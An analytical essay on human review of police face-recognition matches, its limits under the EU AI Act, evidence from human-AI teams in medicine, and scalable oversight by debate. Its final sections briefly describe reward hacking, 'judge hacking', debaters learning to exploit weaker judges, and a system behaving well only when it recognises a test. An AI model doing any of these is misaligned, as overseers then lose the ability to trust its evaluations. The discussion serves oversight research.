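| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only with an overview of many results and the power to act |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only reasons about resemblance |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person | Hardly, since the two never meet |
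| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | In name, but with little control |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A little |
| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | Yes |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Yes |

Face reviewers are best suited to the roles that protect suspects least. One such role is adding friction to surveillance, which privacy scholars have long argued does harm partly because it is so cheap. Review would add little friction to police searches, since about 15 full-time officers could spend five minutes on each of the 291,341 searches that police in England and Wales ran in the year to March 2026. It adds almost none to live cameras, because officers review only the alerts. In Western Australia, officers reviewed 292 alerts while the software scanned 1.38 million faces.

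Crootof and colleagues use police face recognition as a test case. They think a regulator would most likely want the person to correct errors and bias, and might also want them to take responsibility, add a human touch to the decision or slow surveillance. They take no position on whether to require a person, but they doubt that doing so would make police more accountable or reduce systemic racism, and they warn that it could amount to "ethics washing".

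### Answering for an arrest

If software alone decided on arrests, a wrongly arrested man would have nobody to question, discipline or sue except an institution. Some people also fear that officials would hand their hardest decisions to software to avoid blame. Requiring a named officer to decide prevents this, however accurate the software is.

The argument works only if the officer really controls the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think a person may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

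One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the reactor vessel. A misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the managers had known for weeks about the faulty pipe that set off the accident, and the designers had not included a gauge for the vessel's water level.

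The person who approves a false match is in a similar position. They didn't choose the threshold, the gallery size or, usually, the photograph, and they may not know how often the software is wrong with images like this one. A large search will also have found the stranger who looks most like the culprit. Unlike the operators, who couldn't see the water, the reviewer can see both photographs, but can't tell from them that the software picked this face from 19 million.

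Fear of blame can also distort the reviewer's answer. Crootof and colleagues describe US doctors who must consult an algorithm that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. The company behind it insists that doctors make the decision, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A police reviewer who rejects a match would similarly have to defend that decision if the man later committed another crime, whereas a reviewer who accepts a wrong match can point to the computer's result.

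Defenders of human decisions can reply that Elish objects to responsibility without control, and that the remedy is to make the person with control responsible. In a police investigation, that person is the officer who decides whether to make an arrest, and who can first wait, call an employer, check an alibi or ask a prosecutor. The detective in the Kentucky case, whom a federal judge refused to shield from a lawsuit, had all these options before he sought a warrant. Accountability is therefore a good reason to have a person decide on the arrest, but a weak reason to have a person check whether the two faces match.

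### Reasons and a hearing

People affected by a decision need reasons, partly so that they can decide whether to accept or fight it. Crootof and colleagues point out that even the designers of some algorithms can't explain how the algorithms reach their conclusions. A person can always offer an explanation, but it may be only a rationalisation. French administrative law tries to prevent this by requiring somebody to understand the algorithm's grounds and explain them.

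A trained examiner might justify a match by pointing to a scar in the same place in both photographs, and the suspect could dispute that. An untrained officer can usually say only that the faces look alike. The software's owner could often give the suspect something more useful without any reviewer. If the report on a match included the size of the gallery, say 19 million photographs, and the share of pairs of different people that the threshold lets through, say one in a million, a defence lawyer could work out that about 19 strangers might be expected to score above the threshold by chance, if the comparisons were independent.

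Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though where the data came from mattered far more. The finding is also about how legitimate decisions seem, and a reviewer who contributes nothing could make a bad decision look better.

The case for a hearing is stronger. A review in the law journal Jotwell argues that powerful bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead with someone who can understand, from their own life, what prison or the loss of benefits means. It cites the US Supreme Court's decision in *Morgan v. United States*, which held that whoever decides a case must also hear it.

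A face reviewer fails this test because they neither hear the suspect nor decide on the arrest, which in Britain is the investigating officer's job. Dillon in Florida and Choudhury in England both told officers that they had been elsewhere, and police had the power to check. The men needed an officer who would act on the answer, and having another person look at the photographs would not have given them another chance to be heard.

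Some legal scholars think that a decision by a machine inherently reduces a person to their data, and that human involvement shows respect in itself. Crootof and colleagues call this the strong form of the argument from dignity. They find it easier to accept a weaker form, which values human decision-makers for what they do, such as listening or considering someone's circumstances. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects the strong form as "neo-Luddite".

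Nobody can refute the strong form of this argument with error rates, because it isn't about errors. But it is hard to apply to a face reviewer. A man who spends a night in a cell because of a false match gains little dignity because two officers he never met also thought the photographs looked alike. If a machine's verdict is degrading, the respect would have to come from the person who deals with him directly.

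### Refusing a search and stopping a system

A person can refuse to take part in something unjust, such as a search for everyone who attended a peaceful protest. An accurate algorithm makes such a search more effective, so accuracy doesn't protect the protesters. Crootof and colleagues mention the view that only humans can judge what morally ought to happen when a general rule gives the wrong result.

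Face reviewers are badly placed to refuse a search, because they see the result after it has run. Stewart and Kukucka also recommend that reviewers compare the faces before reading the file, but a reviewer who knows nothing about the case can't tell whether police are looking for a murderer or a demonstrator. Someone other than the face reviewer therefore needs to decide whether to refuse, and that person must see the request before the search.

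The AI Act gives judges and other authorities some of the power to refuse a search. It forbids police to run untargeted searches of recorded images, with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. But its exception for first identifications removes the outside check from many ordinary searches, so any refusal would have to come from an officer or supervisor.

People also need to be able to stop a system that has gone wrong. Under Article 14, developers must enable overseers to disregard or reverse any output and to halt the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

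Reviewers who see one match at a time could easily miss a reason to stop the system. London's live face recognition cameras produced 17 false alerts out of 2,878 between January and October 2026. An officer who dealt with 100 alerts would expect fewer than one false one. If the share of false alerts tripled, the officer would expect about two, which could easily be chance. Across the whole force, false alerts would rise from 17 to about 51, which the force should notice. The power to stop the system is therefore most useful to someone who sees all the results, and that person doesn't need to look at any faces.

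### Does review make a flawed system look safe?

Human review has become the default safeguard for government AI in the US, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem legitimate without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green's examples include Detroit's police chief, who blamed investigators when a face match went wrong. The investigators may well have deserved some of the blame, but his explanation leaves out whoever chose the software and its settings.

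British policing partly fits this description. Published rules require officers to corroborate every match, but inspectors found that some made too few enquiries.

However, Green's claim that people can't do the job is too broad for face matching. It is fair for searches that use good photographs and return only candidates above a score threshold. But when a search always returns a candidate, even untrained reviewers can probably remove many false matches.

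Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when someone had reviewed them. A defender of review can say that it halved the error rate, though the reviewed cases may already have been different. Green could answer that nearly half of the accusations were still false, and that a system this bad should never have been used, even with reviewers. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

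Supporters of oversight can also reply that agencies should improve it, with better training, displays and staffing. Green doesn't rule this out but would reverse the usual order by requiring an agency, before it adopts a system, to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case through democratic procedures.

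Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft of the AI Act left nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a whole, because users only had to follow the developer's instructions. The final text requires users to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but not to measure how often those overseers are right. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), tests of compliance are likely to range from simple checklists to costly experiments. Two signatures would satisfy the two-person rule on a checklist, even if the second reviewer always copied the first.

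The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is probably not enough to prevent it, since wrong labels on pairs of faces swayed people even when researchers told them to ignore the labels.

Human review of face matches is easier to test properly than most kinds of oversight, because an agency can mix pairs with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work. A police force that had required human review for years without running such a test would be a clear example of what Green describes.

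### The people whom a veto harms

Human review can also harm people when a reviewer rejects a true match. A burglar may go on to rob somebody else, or a missing child may stay missing for longer. These victims never learn about the reviewer's mistake, so they can't complain, and newspapers don't report it.

A defender of the veto can answer that arresting an innocent person is worse than missing a culprit, because the state itself, rather than somebody else, does the wrong. Most legal traditions accept some lost convictions to protect the innocent, and that is a good reason to count a false match as much worse than a missed one.

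But it is a reason to be cautious, and an agency can be cautious without a reviewer. In the earlier example with good photographs, a higher threshold prevented as many false matches as the reviewer's veto did and lost about a tenth as many true ones. The threshold is then the better choice for anyone who wants to protect innocent people with the least harm to victims. With poor photographs, the veto protects innocent people better.

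This doesn't affect the arguments from accountability, giving reasons and a fair hearing, because they require somebody to be responsible for what happens after the identification, not to have a veto over it.

### Keeping people responsible without a second look at faces

When photographs are good and thresholds have been tested, an agency could leave the face comparison to the algorithm and have people make the decisions around it. With poor images or candidate lists that have no threshold, human comparison still improves the result.

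The main change is that a person decides what action to take, not whether the faces match. The software reports a match with its score, the threshold, the size of the gallery and the expected number of chance matches. The investigator can't overrule it just because the faces look different to them. They decide what the match justifies, which may be a phone call, a request for payment records, a voluntary interview or, with enough other evidence, an arrest. Before an arrest, they write down the evidence that doesn't depend on resemblance and sign it. The suspect can then question that officer and dispute the written reasons.

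The EU's two-person rule, as it stands, would not allow this because it requires people to confirm the identification. A country could use the exception for police and require independent evidence instead. If it used the exception without requiring such evidence or another safeguard, it would lose a partly effective safeguard and gain only speed.

Investigators can still put too much weight on a match, as the known wrongful arrests show. Requiring them to record other evidence would make that harder but not impossible, because they could record a weak lineup or a vague description. The other measures are meant to catch such failures and to control what no single investigator can.

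A person must set the threshold for a match, because how many lost leads are worth one fewer false match is a question of values that no algorithm can settle. A threshold also affects far more people than any reviewer does. Under a procedure like Green's, British police chiefs would have had to publicly defend their 2024 decisions to raise the threshold and then lower it again, with figures on how many of the lost leads were right. Voters might still approve a bad threshold, since they may care more about burglaries than about the rare innocent suspect, but they could see who had chosen it and why.

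Crootof and colleagues suggest using performance measures to pursue accuracy without a person in each decision. For face matching, useful figures would include the share of matches that proved wrong, broken down by image quality and ethnic group, and the number of arrests that followed wrong matches. Dividing the errors by all the faces scanned, as the Western Australian force does, makes the rate look negligible. The AI Act requires annual reports on searches of recorded images, but these go to regulators, may combine several deployments and need only describe the system's use. The Act doesn't require police to publish their error rates.

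Published figures depend on complete records, and inspectors in England and Wales found that forces didn't always log their searches. An outside auditor could check how cases ended for a random sample of matches and look for unreported errors. Seeded tests like the Blue Watchlist would also measure misses, which ordinary case records can't do. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in the US after a face search. However, the Act also requires police to record each search in the case file, which regulators may ask to see.

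A right of appeal concentrates human attention on the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, 4,965 matches from good photographs included 15 false ones, so somebody who checked them all would find one error in 331. Suppose all 15 wrongly matched people appealed, and so did one in ten of the others. The appeal body would hear 510 cases, and one in 34 would be a mistake. It would also hear from the people concerned, who often know where they were on the day in question.

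Appeals have drawbacks too. They can correct false matches but not missed ones, because a culprit the software missed won't appeal. They also come too late if the arrest has already happened. Inviting a suspect to answer questions before an arrest would help, except when he might flee or destroy evidence. In the UK, a suspect has the rights to information about a decision and to contest it only if no person was meaningfully involved in making it. Parliament could extend these rights to any significant decision that relied on a face match. But police don't have to honour them where doing so would harm an investigation, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

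Crootof and colleagues note that US judges regularly hold the operator of a robot liable for accidents, rather than the people who designed or bought it. A law could instead make the police force or company that uses face recognition pay for wrongful arrests, whichever officer approved the match. The organisation chooses the software, sets the threshold, trains the staff and decides how much corroboration to demand, so it can do the most to prevent further mistakes. Individual officers would still be held responsible for dishonesty or for ignoring an obvious alibi.

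If police forces are liable only for wrongful arrests, they might become too cautious, since few victims of an uncaught burglar can sue over a match threshold that was set too high. Officers who want more leads push in the other direction, as they did in 2024, so this risk is probably small. A bigger problem is that suspects can't sue or appeal over a match they don't know about. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but a separate directive governs what police must disclose. Unless police have to tell suspects that a case began with a face search, victims of false matches will often be unable to sue or appeal.

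## What does this case show about overseeing AI that outperforms people?

In many tasks besides face matching, people who can overrule a stronger AI make less accurate decisions than the AI would alone. Face matching is unusual in that anyone with labelled photographs can check whether the algorithm or the reviewer was right. Checking is much harder when an AI drafts treatment plans or writes software.

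### Is face matching typical?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It made 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever did better alone, expressing each difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different measures could be pooled.

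| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

Face matching with a modern algorithm falls into the worse-performing group on both splits, because the reviewer chooses between fixed answers and the algorithm outperforms the reviewer.

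In one of the pooled studies, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The researchers used the same screen and pool of participants for several tasks, and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

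The losses may instead come from letting the weaker partner decide, whether that is a person or a machine. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems in the analysis, so the stronger partner usually decided only when people outperformed the AI. Fusion, which lets neither partner decide, produced gains with older face algorithms, but the proximal accuracy rule limits those gains to people whose accuracy is close to the algorithm's.

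The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will score higher by luck, and the team is then compared with that higher score. This effect is largest when the two are close, so it probably explains little of the loss where the AI was well ahead.

*AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 analysis by the same three researchers, also found that teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis. The average loss was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 before, but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Leaving out 8 unusual experiments of the 54 that tested the AI alone reduced the loss to 0.20, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

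*AutoAnalysis* found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. But the idea suits police work, where an algorithm can compare the faces while an officer checks alibis and phone records.

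### Doctors and diagnostic AI

Doctors are a useful comparison because they have years of training, unlike most people in the face matching experiments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

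Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors the same kind of test but a more structured way to use the AI, a customised version of GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section, or 90% according to its abstract.

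The structured method seems to have recovered most of the accuracy that doctors lost in the earlier trial, but the assisted doctors didn't outperform the AI alone. The difference between them wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers, so they could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

Answering first helped people match faces, but doctors who answered first did no better. One reason could be that they pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before it considered the doctor's view, but they saw signs in the transcripts that it hadn't. A reviewer and an AI can each bias the other. Face recognition algorithms don't have this problem because they receive only the images.

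Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings. In each, assisted clinicians beat unassisted ones, and the AI alone beat both. They found an exception outside medicine, in a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, where people and AI together did better than either alone.

Evidence like this has led some people to argue that doctors should stop checking certain kinds of AI. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors wrote in the medical journal JAMA that having people correct a superior AI is likely to worsen its performance. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod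 Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association disagreed. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. He didn't claim that doctors improve the accuracy of an AI that outperforms them. Like some of the arguments for human decisions about arrests, his argument is about how people should be treated, so it can't be settled by comparing error rates.

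Another doctor, Sumant Ranji, questions the evidence in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that many of the studies test single steps, such as choosing a diagnosis, and often use simulated patients. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that a better score on a written case may not make anyone healthier, but because it tested doctors with AI, it doesn't show that AI alone would do worse. Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations.

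There are also still few trials. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten suitable studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy, and their pooled result was compatible with AI making doctors anywhere from 0.08 to 33 times as likely to be right.

Some medical results do show a gain. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. Fusion worked for the same reason when face algorithms were about as accurate as the people. The study doesn't conflict with the trials, because in those a single doctor saw the AI's answer and then decided.

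### What carries over to other kinds of AI

A supervisor's own mistakes matter more as the AI gets better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. If an AI makes a serious mistake in one message in 1,000 and doctors catch 30% of those mistakes, they would cancel the benefit by spoiling one good message in about 3,300.

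Chess suggests that people can improve on a stronger computer's results for years, though that advantage may not last. According to Medical Economics, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. If those teams were still ahead until shortly before 2017, people kept contributing for about a decade after they stopped winning alone. Chess players had time to consult their computers and study the computers' weaknesses, but a police officer with a phone usually doesn't have that time.

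The remaining mistakes also look right, as when a look-alike passes a strict face matching threshold. A message drafted by a good AI can have a similar problem. If it leaves out a drug warning, every sentence may still be true, and the doctor has to notice what is missing. The doctors in the 2025 study missed such omissions about as often as they missed false statements.

This is why the accuracy of each partner isn't enough to predict whether a check will work. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes medicine safer only if that reader doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. A hospital could test this in advance by giving doctors and the AI the same cases separately and counting the cases both got wrong.

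Records can also show that a person approved an AI's output when that person didn't really check it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which 389 radiologists read while a US hospital system introduced an AI. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. The researchers can't tell which from the records.

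The amount of attention that radiologists paid to the AI doesn't settle it either. The system logged how often they moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Those who did so for 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the clots it flagged. But radiologists who did so for only 8% of alerts agreed 81% of the time, and so did those who did it for 45%. A manager who saw only the 81% could not tell a radiologist who examined the alerts from one who mostly ignored them. (Ignoring an alert isn't the same as ignoring the scan, which radiologists read in any case.)

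Khosravi and Huo propose a way to test whether a check is worth keeping. An organisation that always combines a person with an AI never sees what either would have done alone. Under their proposal, it would repeat one random sample of tasks with only the person and another with only the AI. It would repeat more of the tasks whose outcomes are hard to predict, and use more samples for whichever comparison is harder to settle. It would keep the combination only if it beat both alternatives after allowing for sampling error.

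In face matching, an agency can easily compare reviewers' decisions with the algorithm's, because the algorithm has already scored every pair a reviewer sees. The agency only has to look up what the threshold would have decided, but finding out whether the reviewer or the algorithm was right takes much more work.

### What does not carry over

Whether two photographs show the same person has a right answer, so an agency can test the algorithm, the reviewer and the two together on photographs of known people and count the mistakes. Some photographs are labeled with the wrong identity, but these errors are far rarer than the mistakes people make when comparing faces. The same test can cover millions of pairs, which makes it possible to measure a false match rate of one in a million.

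Most work that people might hand to an AI is harder to grade than face recognition. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. Only the final diagnosis had a fixed correct answer, so the graders relied on their own judgment for the rest. If an AI's reasoning became better than theirs, they might mark its best ideas as mistakes. In the hospital system, only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had another scan within 30 days, so the records seldom showed whether the radiologist or the AI had been right.

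Face matching is also a narrow task, and when the photographs are good, raising one threshold can replace a reviewer's veto. An AI that writes treatment plans has no single setting that trades one kind of mistake for another. A hospital could tell it to be more cautious, but a cautious plan can still be wrong in many ways. Human review may therefore be worth keeping in such tasks, even if the reviewers are no better than those who check face matches, because the alternatives are worse.

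A matcher has no aims and doesn't benefit from a reviewer's approval. It gives a pair of images the same score in a test as in real use. Its convincing mistakes are a by-product of the threshold and the size of the gallery.

Other AI systems can learn to make convincing mistakes. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards wrong answers that the raters miss. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit the biases of whoever judges them. A system with aims might also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Error rates on labelled cases, which make it reasonable to trust a face matcher without a reviewer, would then be weaker evidence of how the system behaves in use.

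In one respect, though, face matching is harder to oversee than more impressive feats of AI. A matcher's score comes without reasons to check, such as a difference in the ears or a missing scar, so the reviewer can only compare the faces again.

In mathematics, by contrast, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. The same can be true of whole theorems. If a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify that each step follows from the ones before. People who could never have found the proof can then rely on it. They still have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches what they wanted to prove, but they don't have to judge the thousands of steps in the proof.

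### Giving a weaker judge something to check

Most AI output falls between a bare score and a formal proof. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable systems. The field's best-known idea is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw they couldn't have found alone once an opponent points it out.

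A face reviewer has no such opponent. In a debate over a difficult match, one system might point out that the man in the custody photograph has a mole on his left cheek and the man in the video doesn't. The other might reply that the video is too blurred to show a mole. The reviewer would then have two specific claims to check, instead of a general impression of likeness. None of the face matching studies above tested this, and it would take a different kind of AI because matchers can't argue.

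Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people across five experiments. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners. Participants first chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief.

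| Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person questions a single AI that argues for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people read a debate and their weighted votes are combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but the small drop with a single AI was not. The single AI defended the false statement as often as the true one and, like a face matcher, gave people only one side. Debate may have worked better because each side gave people reasons to doubt the other.

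After reading a debate, people were still wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people also answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

When AI models served as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. Both models were more accurate before reading anything than people were afterwards. The comparison is rough because many of the people, unlike the models, had been given mistaken beliefs to start with. Still, debate, like a face algorithm's answer, made people more accurate without making them as accurate as the available AI.

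That would be a failure if the aim were only to get the right answer. But oversight is also meant to catch cases where the stronger system is wrong or is misleading its users, and to give it accurate feedback in training. A judge who is right 58% of the time could still be useful for this if the errors were random, since averaging many judgments would cancel them out. The judge would be much less useful if the errors were systematic, because a system in training could learn to exploit them.

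Early results from training AI with debate are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which it reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In another study from the same year, training against a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Debate doesn't remove the problem of a growing gap either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues from 2025 that measured oversight in four games, including a debate, a search for hidden flaws in computer code, and Mafia, in which players try to identify secret opponents. For a given gap in ability, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

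Other methods of scalable oversight break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. This helps as long as each smaller question is easier to judge than the whole. For example, it is easier to judge whether two photographs show the same scar than whether they show the same man, but only if the camera recorded the scar clearly. Whether the smaller questions are easier in difficult research is an open question, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some may stay hard enough for experts to disagree about them.
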